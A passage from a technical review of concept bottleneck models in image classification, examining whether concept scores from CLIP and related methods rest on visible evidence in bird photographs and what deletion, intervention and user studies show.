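| Aniraj and colleagues | None beyond attribute labels | Advantage of the right part in predicting attributes | 0.035 → 0.056 | Attribute precision: 34.7 → 34.2 | Other parts hidden from the network |

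The two localization percentages are not comparable. Huang and colleagues allow an error of 45 pixels in each direction, about a fifth of the image's width if the images are 224 pixels wide. Ramachandram allows an error of one patch, about a thirtieth of the width. But Huang and colleagues crop their photographs, which makes the parts larger and further apart. The models also use different backbones and concept labels.

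Only Huang and colleagues' main results include a test that deletes the named part and checks the concept predictions, but the test has no control that deletes a different part. Early masking prevents the second stage from using pixels outside the mask, which is a different kind of evidence from measuring whether it uses them. But masking cannot separate concepts that share a region, as with Ngo and colleagues' isolated head reader. For those concepts, the most direct test is still to change one attribute and leave its neighbours unchanged.

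## Do concept scores taken from vision-language models rest on the right evidence?

Most of the remedies so far need people to label concepts or mark body parts. Many newer CBMs avoid this work by taking their concept scores, or the labels used to train their concept predictors, from a vision-language model such as CLIP. Their concept scores then depend on whatever that model uses to match a phrase to an image, instead of on CUB's majority vote.

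### How a phrase becomes a concept score

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an image and a phrase into vectors of the same length. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The phrases usually come from a language model prompted with the class names, so nobody has to label any concepts. CBMs use this kind of model in several ways:

- LaBo passes the CLIP scores directly to the label predictor.
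- A label-free CBM trains a linear layer on the features of a frozen image network, so that its output for "black beak" rises and falls across the training images as the CLIP score does.
- VLG-CBM trains a similar layer on yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a network that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes.
- A post-hoc CBM gets its direction for each concept from a separate collection of labelled images or, if the frozen network is CLIP's own image encoder, from the phrase's text vector.

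CLIP scores a phrase against one vector for the whole image. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the score as a sum:

S = Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i A_ilh + ε

Here A_ilh is what patch i of the image adds to the score through attention head h in layer l. Attention heads gather information from the patches. The last term, ε, is the rest of the score. Any patch can add to the score for any phrase, so the patches that add to the score for "tail" need not show a tail.

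Suppose a bird covers 60 image patches, six of which show its tail. Each tail patch adds 0.005 to the score for "tail", and each of the other 54 adds 0.004 because birds and tails usually appear together. The score is 0.246, and 0.216 of it, or 88%, comes from patches that don't show the tail.

### High scores for things that are not visible

Kazmierczak and colleagues use the term "concept hallucination" for cases where CLIP infers a concept from its context. They tested for this on CUB, on ImageNet photographs with annotated object parts, and on MonumAI, a collection of monuments with annotated elements such as arches and columns. For a class and a concept closely linked to it, they compared images of the class that show the concept, images of the class that don't, and images of another class that lacks the concept. They repeated the random sampling ten times for each combination.

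| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class, without the concept | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The first three columns of numbers are average CLIP scores. The failure rate is how often a class's images without the concept scored higher on average than its images with it. A score unaffected by the concept would fail half the time, so CLIP did no better than chance on CUB. Switching to another class lowered the average score by 1.4 to 4.4 points, while the concept's visibility changed it by less than 0.2.

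The comparison is not quite fair to CLIP because the images that don't show the concept include many more close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues say tend to raise the scores. Removing the concept from the same photograph gives a better comparison. CLIP does respond somewhat to visible attributes, since on SUB it chose the substituted attribute far more often than chance.

### How much of the score survives deletion?

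For that comparison, *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* drew boxes around the relevant parts in 300 images per dataset, or around the lesions in 100 images of skin disease, and set all pixels inside the boxes to zero. The table shows the percentage of the concept score that remained. LCBM is the paper's own model.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet animals | Skin disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 87.2 | 93.6 | 80.9 |
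| VLG-CBM | 90.4 | 98.7 | 88.7 |
| LCBM | 79.3 | 88.4 | 65.8 |

These percentages make the scores look less sensitive than they are, because the researchers first squashed each score into the range 0 to 1. Their figures imply that the label-free score on CUB fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. Before squashing, that is a fall from about 1.8 to 1.1, or 40%. A raw score of zero becomes 0.5, so even a score that had lost all its positive evidence would keep 58% of its squashed value. (These estimates are not in the paper, and they treat averages as if they were single scores.)

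However, the test has no control in which a different region is deleted, so some of the drop may come from the black box itself. Raman and colleagues used such a control and found that label-free scores on CUB changed little under either kind of mask. Either way, a user who sees a score of 0.75 for "black beak" would think the beak is black, although the image no longer shows the beak.

### Accurate labels from inaccurate concepts

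Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that species accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. They used a synthetic dataset called Elements, in which each image shows one object with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. For each source of concept labels, they trained a label predictor on the resulting concept scores. They also applied a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. All values are percentages.

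| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained label predictor | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, visually different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The first two rows are post-hoc CBMs, the next three are label-free CBMs and the last is VLG-CBM. Guessing the class would give about 3%. The trained label predictor is almost perfect in every row because it learns to use whatever the scores contain, whether or not they match the concepts they are named after.

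Schmalwasser and colleagues used random directions in a network's features as "concepts". As they added more directions, class accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than those with the same number of random directions.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the algebra of many recent CBMs, including label-free CBMs and VLG-CBM. If f(x) is the image's feature vector, W_c the linear concept layer and W_f the linear label predictor, the output is

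W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x), where W = W_f W_c.

The two layers together form one linear classifier on the original features, so with enough concepts, training can produce nearly the same classifier whatever the concepts are called. Models that used random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside the concept layer so that accuracy depends more on the choice of concepts. This makes accuracy a better test of a concept list, but it doesn't tie the scores to the right evidence, because they still train the concept layer to match a vision-language model's scores for the whole image.

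### Why CLIP's errors do not average out

In the Elements results, random errors in a quarter of the labels did almost no harm, while CLIP's labels led to a concept accuracy of only 56%. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain the difference by asking whether the best concept layer for the machine's labels, c̃, is also the best one for the true labels, c*. For the usual linear concept layers, the gradient of the true loss at that point is proportional to

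average over images of (c̃(x) − c*(x)) f(x).

If the gradient is zero, the layer is also optimal for the true labels. The gradient is zero when the labels are correct or when their errors are unrelated to the network's features. But if a vision-language model labels every image that contains water "boat", its errors correlate with the features for water, so the gradient is not zero and the concept layer learns to treat water as evidence of a boat.

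Random flips don't quite meet this condition either, although Schmalwasser and colleagues use them as their example of harmless errors. Flipping a quarter of the labels changes the average label from 1 to 0.75 where the concept is present, and from 0 to 0.25 where it is absent. The errors are therefore related to any feature that detects the concept. Both averages stay on the correct side of 0.5, however, which explains why concept accuracy barely falls. (This point is not in the paper.)

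On the first 50 CUB concepts, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all significantly correlated with the network's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the strength of this correlation to choose between labelling methods. On Elements, Grounding DINO would be preferred because it has the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). Yet the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels reached 4% with the fixed rule, by far the lowest result in the table.

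Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts, probably because training on natural photographs did not prepare it for simple shapes on a white background. If most concepts are absent from an image, missing the few that are present lowers concept accuracy only slightly but makes it impossible to tell the classes apart. So the correlation alone is a poor guide to which labels are best.

A post-hoc CBM that learns its concepts from a separate image collection has a different problem, since stripes on a fabric may not look like stripes on a bird. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training a classifier to tell that collection apart from the new images the CBM is applied to. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. On Elements, this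 distance correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy, and calculating it requires no concept labels for the new images.

All of these tests measure whether concept scores are correct on the intended images, which is how Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness. By that definition, a predictor that identified a bird's species and looked up the concepts for that species would count as faithful on CUB with class-level labels.

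### Labels from an object detector

To improve the labels, VLG-CBM marks a concept as present if Grounding DINO draws a box for it with confidence above a set threshold. This should prevent some hallucinations, because a phrase that describes the species in general gets no label unless the detector finds a matching region in the image.

However, the labels record only whether a box exists, not its location, so the concept layer can still use any cue that predicts a box. If most photographs of blue jays get a box for "blue crown", the layer can predict that concept by recognising a blue jay, without detecting the crown.

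The results of *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* fit this explanation. GPT-4o, prompted to be lenient, rated 68% of the concepts contributing most to VLG-CBM's predictions on CUB as present in the image, compared with 45% for the label-free CBM. But VLG-CBM's Grad-CAM maps covered the named part less often (54% compared with 65%), and its scores changed less when the part was deleted. The detector makes the concepts more accurate without making the scores depend more on the right region.

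It also limits which concepts a model can use. Tapli and colleagues point out that a pipeline of this kind cannot label contextual cues or non-visual concepts such as abstract relations. This limit matters little for leg colour, but more for scenes or medical images where the relevant concept is a relation between several things.

### Separating CLIP's score by attention head

Kazmierczak and colleagues instead change how CLIP's score is added up. Their method, CHILI, gives less weight to attention heads that respond mainly to context:

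1. For each head in each layer, arrange the contributions A_ilh as a map over the image. Smooth the map to remove isolated peaks, which often hold information about the whole image.
2. In images where the concept has been outlined, compare the patches with above-average values to the outline. The overlap, IoU, is the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
3. Give the head the weight w = average of (1 − e^(−α·IoU)), where α controls how fast the weight grows with the overlap.
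4. Multiply each head's map by its weight and add up all the values to get the new concept score.

This changes the evidence behind the score only indirectly. The weight applies to a whole head, so a head that usually highlights the tail still adds contributions from every other patch. The patches also exchange information in earlier layers, and Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such indirect effects.

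The new score is better at telling images that show a concept from images of the same class that don't. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. In a random pair of CUB images of the same class, one with the part visible and one without, the image with the part gets the higher score only 53% of the time.

Using the new scores in a CBM lowered class accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset. Kazmierczak and colleagues take the especially small drop on CUB, from 65.05% to 64.90%, as a sign that the classifier relies mainly on the object. But the scores detect visible parts poorly, so it is at least as likely that they still mostly reflect the species. CHILI also needs concept outlines to set its weights, so it loses some of the convenience of working without annotations.

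### One prototype per concept

LCBM, the model from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, trains the concept predictor to draw on particular places. It gets its guidance from CLIP, but applies CLIP to small crops instead of the whole image:

1. Cut the image into a 7 by 7 grid of overlapping crops, and let CLIP score every concept on each crop. For each crop of a CUB photograph, keep the seven concepts with the highest scores.
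2. Give each concept a prototype, and compare it with the image network's features at every position.
3. At each position, mix the prototypes of the seven selected concepts according to their similarity to the features there. Train the prototypes by predicting the species from the average mixture.
4. Use the similarities between prototypes and positions as a target map for each concept. A localization loss penalises differences between this map and the positions that actually contribute to the concept score.

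Like most CBMs, LCBM uses average pooling and a linear layer, so its concept score is a sum of contributions from individual positions. The localization loss acts on these contributions, so it changes how much each position adds to the score, not just how the score is displayed. But as with other losses on maps, the features at each position can still contain information from the rest of the bird.

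The loss also compares only the relative contributions of different positions. Nothing in the total loss compares a concept score with a label for whether the concept is present. A map for "black beak" could therefore be well placed while the score was too high or too low. (This follows from the loss functions and is not in the paper.)

Grad-CAM maps of LCBM covered the named part in 72% of cases on CUB and 82% on ImageNet animals, compared with 65% and 57% for the label-free CBM. But the maps' overlap with the annotated boxes barely improved, from 28.3% to 29.7% on CUB and from 26.3% to 28.6% on the animals. Larger maps would produce this pattern, because they are more likely to include the right point but also cover more of the wrong area. The overlap improved more clearly on photographs of cars, from 18.2% to 30.4%.

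The deletion test is a better check than Grad-CAM, because the localization loss trains almost the same quantity that Grad-CAM displays. Deleting the named part lowered LCBM's scores more than the other models' scores. By the same estimate as before, LCBM's raw score on CUB fell by almost 60%, compared with 40% for the label-free CBM. This is the best evidence that any of these remedies makes the score depend more on the named part, but without a control deletion, LCBM might just be more sensitive to black boxes in the image.

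Its guidance can still be wrong, because CLIP assigns the concepts to each crop. The crops have to be large enough for CLIP to recognise the part. Reducing them from 56 to 32 pixels lowered the share of the annotated box that the maps covered from 51% to 44%.

### Maps that only partly determine the score

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds concept maps into the model, so users don't need Grad-CAM. A 1 by 1 convolution, which applies the same weights to the features at each position separately, produces one map per concept. The model also compares a summary of the whole image with each concept. A cross-attention module combines the maps with these whole-image similarities to give the concept scores, so a score can use evidence that doesn't appear in the concept's map.

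None of the loss terms specifies where in the image a concept should be. The loss combines the class error, the concept error measured against true concept labels, and an entropy term that favours having only a few active concepts at each position. An optional contrastive term makes concept scores more similar for images of the same class and less similar for images of different classes. The abstract presents this contrastive loss as important, but Zhang and colleagues turn it off by default because they found that it made class accuracy and map overlap less stable.

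On RIVAL-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals with outlined attributes, SL-CBM's maps had an IoU of 16.2%, slightly below the 17.1% of CSS, an earlier CLIP-based CBM. SL-CBM did better, at 44.6% compared with 39.3%, on a measure that divides the area shared by the map and the outline by the area of the map alone. That measure doesn't penalise a map for missing most of the concept, so it favours small maps. The comparison also involves two ways of drawing maps, because the CSS maps came from Grad-CAM and SL-CBM's did not.

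Zhang and colleagues also masked images according to the maps, but they recorded the change in class probability, not in concept score. Correcting concepts on CUB improved SL-CBM's predictions and worsened those of the other two models they tested. They attribute this difference to SL-CBM's better locality, but its much higher concept accuracy (83.7%, compared with 69.4% and 59.2%) could explain the difference equally well. So far, the evidence mostly shows that SL-CBM produces more useful maps.

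### Removing everything outside the object

A phrase such as "head: streamlined front profile" could fit a fish or the person holding it. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with OA-CBM, a model that pairs every attribute with a part and tries to score it only on the main object. The model measures how well each concept fits each image position, then smooths these values across neighbouring positions and related concepts. A second module groups positions into a mask of the object. The model multiplies each concept's map of smoothed values by this mask and pools the result into the concept score.

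The mask directly removes the contributions of background positions, which a map drawn afterwards does not do. But it keeps the whole object without separating its parts, so positions on the head can still add to the score for a tail concept. Because this is late masking, features on the bird can also still contain information about the background.

The mask introduces its own errors. It can cut off valid evidence, such as a bird's tail, or include irrelevant evidence, such as a branch. According to the conference slides for *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, the predicted object masks had an IoU of 83.1% with the true masks on ImageNet and 72.1% on CUB.

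The supplement to *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* reports that, for one version of the model built on DINO features, the IoU for bird parts on CUB fell from 69.1% with the true object masks to 33.0% with the model's own masks.

OA-CBM's training data for birds share a weakness with CUB's class-level labels. The part outlines come from individual photographs of 70 species, but GPT-5 wrote the attributes for whole species. For example, "mid-gray mantle over clean white underparts" applies to every California, herring and western gull. The outlines teach the model where the body is, but the species determines which description of it is correct. A model could therefore fit these labels perfectly by recognising the gull from its head and assigning the matching description to its body.

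## What does a correct concept score establish?

Suppose a CBM gives "black tail" a score of 0.97, and the bird in the photograph does have a black tail. A user might conclude any of the following:

- Presence: the bird probably has a black tail.
- Detection: the score is high because the tail in the photograph looks black.
- Reliance: the model predicted this species partly because of the "black tail" score.

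Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. A network might recognise the species from the head and output the concepts that species usually has. Its scores for tail concepts can then be correct even though it detected nothing on the tail, and its species prediction may still depend on those scores. Another network might detect the tail concepts perfectly but give them no weight when predicting the species.

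| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Presence | Accuracy on similar images, measured against labels that describe each image |
| Detection | Tests that hide or change the tail and leave the rest of the bird alone |
| Reliance | Tests that change the score and record what happens to the label |

Concept accuracy on familiar images supports only the claim that a concept is present in an image, because accuracy doesn't depend on what evidence the concept predictor relied on or how the label predictor used the scores.

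On CUB, even this support is weaker than a concept accuracy of 95% suggests, because the class-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. In roughly 35% of the conflicts that Saralajew and colleagues counted, the class-level label marks a concept as present that the annotator did not record. If a fifth of the class-level labels are "present", a model that reproduced them perfectly would report about 22 concepts per photograph, and the annotator would not have recorded about seven of them. (This estimate is not in the paper, and annotators will have overlooked some of the seven.)

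### Is context legitimate evidence?

The best defence of a predictor that judges one part of a bird from the rest is that people do the same. A birdwatcher who sees a crow with its tail hidden behind a branch will say the tail is black, and will almost always be right.

Context also helps when the tail is visible but hard to see. Suppose the rest of the bird makes the odds of a black tail 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The tail is in shadow, and it is twice as likely to look the way it does if it is black than if it is not. Multiplying the odds by two gives 38 to 1, or about 97%. Someone who ignored the rest of the bird and started from even odds would reach only 67%.

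Raman and colleagues list this defence among the misconceptions about locality. They accept that correlated cues can make a predictor accurate, but argue that relying on them endangers the separation between concepts and labels, so the scores can no longer explain the label. They also argue that it makes the predictor less robust to changes elsewhere in the image.

If "blue crown" gets a high score because the network has recognised a blue jay, the explanation "this is a blue jay because its crown is blue" is circular. Ten scores all inferred from the bird's head would also look to a user like ten separate reasons.

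Two photographs of a species that usually has a black tail show how far the reply holds. In one, a branch hides the tail. In the other, the tail is visibly white, which makes "black tail" 1,000 times less likely. The table gives the scores of three hypothetical predictors, assuming that a fifth of all birds have black tails.

| Evidence the predictor uses | Tail hidden | White tail in plain view |
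|---|---|---|
| Tail only | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Rest of the bird only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The case for using context is strong when the tail is hidden. The tail-only predictor can do no better than the base rate, and Raman and colleagues accept that the colour of a hidden tail has to be inferred from other parts. It is reasonable here to claim that the concept is present, but false to claim that the predictor detected it. A birdwatcher would say "probably black, but I can't see it", whereas a score of 0.95 looks the same whether or not the tail was visible.

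Raman and colleagues are right about cases where the white tail is plainly visible, because the predictor that uses only the rest of the bird is then confidently wrong about a visible feature. On SUB, the standard CBMs made this kind of error in almost half of the cases. Users also gain the most from checking the concepts when a bird is unusual, since the species alone would suggest the wrong answer.

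Using context is therefore acceptable for the presence claim if a clear view of the part can overrule it. Locality is a stricter requirement. The predictor that uses both kinds of evidence would violate it, because its score depends on the rest of the bird when the tail is hidden. Yet this predictor gives the most sensible answer in both photographs. For the detection claim, a user would also need to know whether the part was visible, and a model could report this as a separate output.

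### Did the score affect the label?

In a standard CBM with a linear label predictor, a user can calculate how much each concept contributes to a species' total from the concept's value and weight. It is harder to establish how much a CEM relies on each concept, because its vectors contain species information that its scores lack. For Saralajew and colleagues' CEM with instance-level labels, a classifier trained on the scores identified 52.2% of species, while one trained on the vectors identified 68.6%.

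A more direct test is to change a concept and see whether the label changes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) runs this test on a synthetic robot classification task. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised a standard CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. A ProbCBM predicted the same class for every robot, and corrections rarely changed that prediction. When a user corrects a concept, a ProbCBM inserts a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training had made the two vectors nearly identical, so the correction barely changed the label predictor's input.

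Setting concept values deliberately wrong is also informative, because a predicted label that doesn't change must depend on something else. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* measures how well a network's internal evidence for each concept matches that concept and how concentrated that evidence is. Models that did better on this measure gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones.

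### Swapping concept predictors between models

Joint training could also produce a private code, in which the "black tail" score carries information that only the model's own label predictor can use. To test for this, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five CBMs jointly on CUB from different random seeds, then connected each concept predictor to the label predictors of the other four. A private code would make these 20 mismatched pairs fail.

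They did not fail. Species accuracy was 70.7% for the original pairs and 70.2% for the mismatched ones.

The result was different on drawings of a single coloured shape, with ten concepts describing its shape, colour, size and position. The drawings fell into five classes, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The researchers varied λ, the weight of the concept error. All values are percentages.

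| λ | Label accuracy, original pairs | Label accuracy, mismatched pairs | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

With a low λ, the original pairs of concept and label predictors still classified the shapes almost perfectly, although the concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. At λ = 0.1, the mismatched accuracy rose to 48.6% when one concept predictor was trained with five label predictors at once, each of which ignored a random fifth of the concepts at every step.

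In another test, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave the CUB label predictors the true concept labels but shuffled which concept was which. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 0.5%, which is chance. The label predictors evidently depend on which concepts are present, not just how many.

These results are good evidence for reliance on CUB but weak evidence about detection. All five concept predictors learned from the same class-level labels, and five predictors that only identified the species and looked up its concepts would be just as interchangeable. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable, which is true only in the sense that the scores agree with those labels.

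One of their examples also suggests a problem with detection. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a dark bird, the five concept predictors gave "grey leg" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model predicted the wrong species. Five predictors that all measured the colour of clearly visible legs should not disagree this much. Comparing independently trained predictors can expose a doubtful score, but their agreement proves little because they may all rely on the same proxy cue.

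### Why a user's correction can mean something else to the model

Saralajew and colleagues argue that ungrounded scores could undermine corrections. An invented example with two equally common bird species, A and B, shows how. The head distinguishes them 95% of the time. The beak is a weak clue, since it is curved in 60% of A's birds and 40% of B's. Class-level labels set by majority vote mark every A as having a curved beak and every B as not having one.

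1. The concept predictor learns to recognise A from the head and gives "curved beak" a score of 1 whenever it does.
2. In training, 95% of the birds with a score of 1 belong to A. The label predictor learns to treat the score as evidence for A with odds of 19 to 1.
3. A user looks at an A whose beak happens to be straight, and changes the score to 0.
4. The label predictor treats the 0 as evidence for B with odds of 19 to 1, and changes a correct label to a wrong one.

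The user's observation should have had only a small effect. A straight beak favours B by 1.5 to 1, while the head still favours A by 19 to 1, so the model should have remained about 93% confident in A. Instead, the correction erased the evidence from the head, because the model had encoded that evidence in the "curved beak" score. In a CBM with 112 concepts, the other scores would still contain much of the evidence from the head, so one correction would rarely change the label. But the correction's effect would still depend on what the score had meant in training, not on what the user saw.

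Independent training solves this only if the concept labels describe individual photographs. With class-level labels, "curved beak" identifies species A perfectly in the example, so the label predictor would give the user's correction even more weight.

Saralajew and colleagues did not test this argument. The usual experiments on CUB cannot refute it if they simulate a user by inserting class-level labels, because each inserted value comes from the species' own list, which the label predictor maps to that species. Given all of these labels, the label predictors in the swapping study identified 99.5% of species. A person describing the photograph would often supply different values.

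Other experiments show that correct concept values can make predictions worse. In *Measuring What Matters*, one CBM variant's score fell from 86.9% to 83.4% after at most one perfect correction per robot. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) finds that correcting several concepts can increase a CBM's error, and attributes this to extra information in the concept representation.

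In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users correct only some of the concepts. They used hybrid CBMs, which pass extra unnamed values to the label predictor alongside the concept scores. On CUB, they chose 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in each set in 512 random orders. Even in models trained to do well once every concept was correct, the average label error rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. A training loss that penalises such increases reduced this share to 51.4%.

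The increases were small. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054 without the new loss and 0.0004 with it. Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections produce combinations of values that did not occur in the label predictor's training. This could easily happen with ungrounded scores, because when a user changes one value, the rest still describe the usual bird of the species. But the experiment does not compare grounded with ungrounded scores, so the argument about corrections is plausible but untested.

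### Do concept scores help people decide?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) measured how 705 people used CBMs. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 distinguished two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". The models used six concepts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support, and each person classified ten items, eight of which the model labelled correctly.

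| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support helped with the emails, with no significant difference between them. With the sparrows, only the two versions that included concepts were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than the label alone.

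About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which was higher than in the label-only group, though barely significantly (p = 0.049). The remaining participants may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation fully explains the increase, because the same exclusion made no difference for the emails.

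With the sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. They classified the bird correctly in 88% of the trials where they changed something and in 79% of the trials where they changed nothing. So they did compare the concepts with the picture, although they left two-thirds of the wrong values unchanged. With the emails, where the concepts were more subjective, changing the concept values did not improve accuracy.

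This is evidence that people can benefit from relying on concept scores, but not that the model detected the concepts. Participants would have seen the same correct "striped chest" if the model had inferred it from the head. The conditions were also favourable, because Bogani and colleagues chose bird photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. They did not vary how accurately the model predicted concepts, and they warn that frequent errors could undermine trust. Even under these conditions, participants who had changed concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did on one of eight trust questions, which asked whether it could outperform a novice.

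### Does the case for harmless leakage cover ungrounded scores?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage, or information beyond the named concepts, is necessary when the concepts don't fully determine the label. For example, a model that has to identify reptiles without a concept for scales needs to get that information some other way.

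Models with almost the same concept score can differ widely in accuracy. With only 22 CUB concepts, an independently trained CBM reached 47.6% species accuracy, while a hybrid CBM with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3%. The AUROC of the named concepts was almost the same, at 93.9 and 93.7.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let Y be the label, X the image, C the true concepts, Ĉ the concept scores and R the extra information. I(A; B | D) is how much B reveals about A once D is known, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. For a hybrid CBM, the conditions are:

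sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; Ĉ_i | R, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

Sufficiency requires the extra values to contain all the information about the label that is in the image but missing from the concepts. Localization requires each concept's information about the label to stay in that concept's score, where a user can change it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalizes label errors made when all concept scores are replaced with the true values.

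With this term, corrections improved the hybrid CBM's accuracy. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species also matched those of the independent CBM, compared with 2.0 without the term. Two independent CBMs with different random seeds matched on an average of 4.5.

Verghese and colleagues prove that localization and sufficiency do not guarantee helpful corrections. In their constructed cases, localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, yet correcting a concept increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the outcome also depends on the label predictor, so the theorem limits the argument but does not refute it.

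This defense applies to information that accompanies the concepts. It does not extend to ungrounded scores, which are based on something other than the evidence for their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga treats reliance on spurious correlations as a legitimate but separate concern, common to neural networks, and does not try to rebut it.

Nor can the two conditions detect the problem on CUB. Suppose a network recognises every species perfectly and copies out its class-level concepts. The scores then equal the concept labels, so localization holds exactly without any extra values. Each species has a unique list of the usual 112 concepts, so nothing about the species remains to be learned from the image, and both sides of the sufficiency condition are zero. The network meets both conditions without checking a single concept. (This follows from the definitions and is not in the paper.)

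An extra pathway might still help indirectly, because in joint training the label error could shape the unnamed values instead of distorting the named scores. But concept labels would still be assigned by class, so training would still reward predicting the tail from the species when the tail is hidden or unusual.

### What would justify saying that the model detected the concept?

Saralajew and colleagues recommend reporting how much species information the concept scores and internal vectors contain, which is mainly relevant to reliance and leakage. For detection, they recommend testing where a score comes from or whether it falls when its evidence is hidden. The checks below are ordered from weakest to strongest. Passing a check supports a claim of detection only for the concept tested and for similar images, because a network may detect head colours properly and still predict tail colours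 without detecting them.

1. The score agrees with labels for individual photographs in which the part is visible. This removes the reward for guessing hidden attributes, but a predictor that uses another part can still pass.
2. The evidence for the score lies on the named part, according to a saliency map or, preferably, a network whose scores come from small patches. A map can be wrong, and the features at the right place may contain information from elsewhere.
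3. Hiding the part makes the score uncertain, while hiding a similar area elsewhere has little effect. This shows that the score depends on the part, although the network might be using the part to recognise the species.
4. Changing only the attribute, in plain view, makes the new value score high and the old one low. Images made in the same way without the change should keep their usual scores. A predictor that looks up the species fails this check, because the rest of the bird still indicates the old value.
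5. The score still follows the attribute when the network receives only the pixels of the named part. This rules out help from the rest of the bird. To rule out cues within the part as well, such as a bill that gives away the eye colour, researchers would also have to vary those cues independently.
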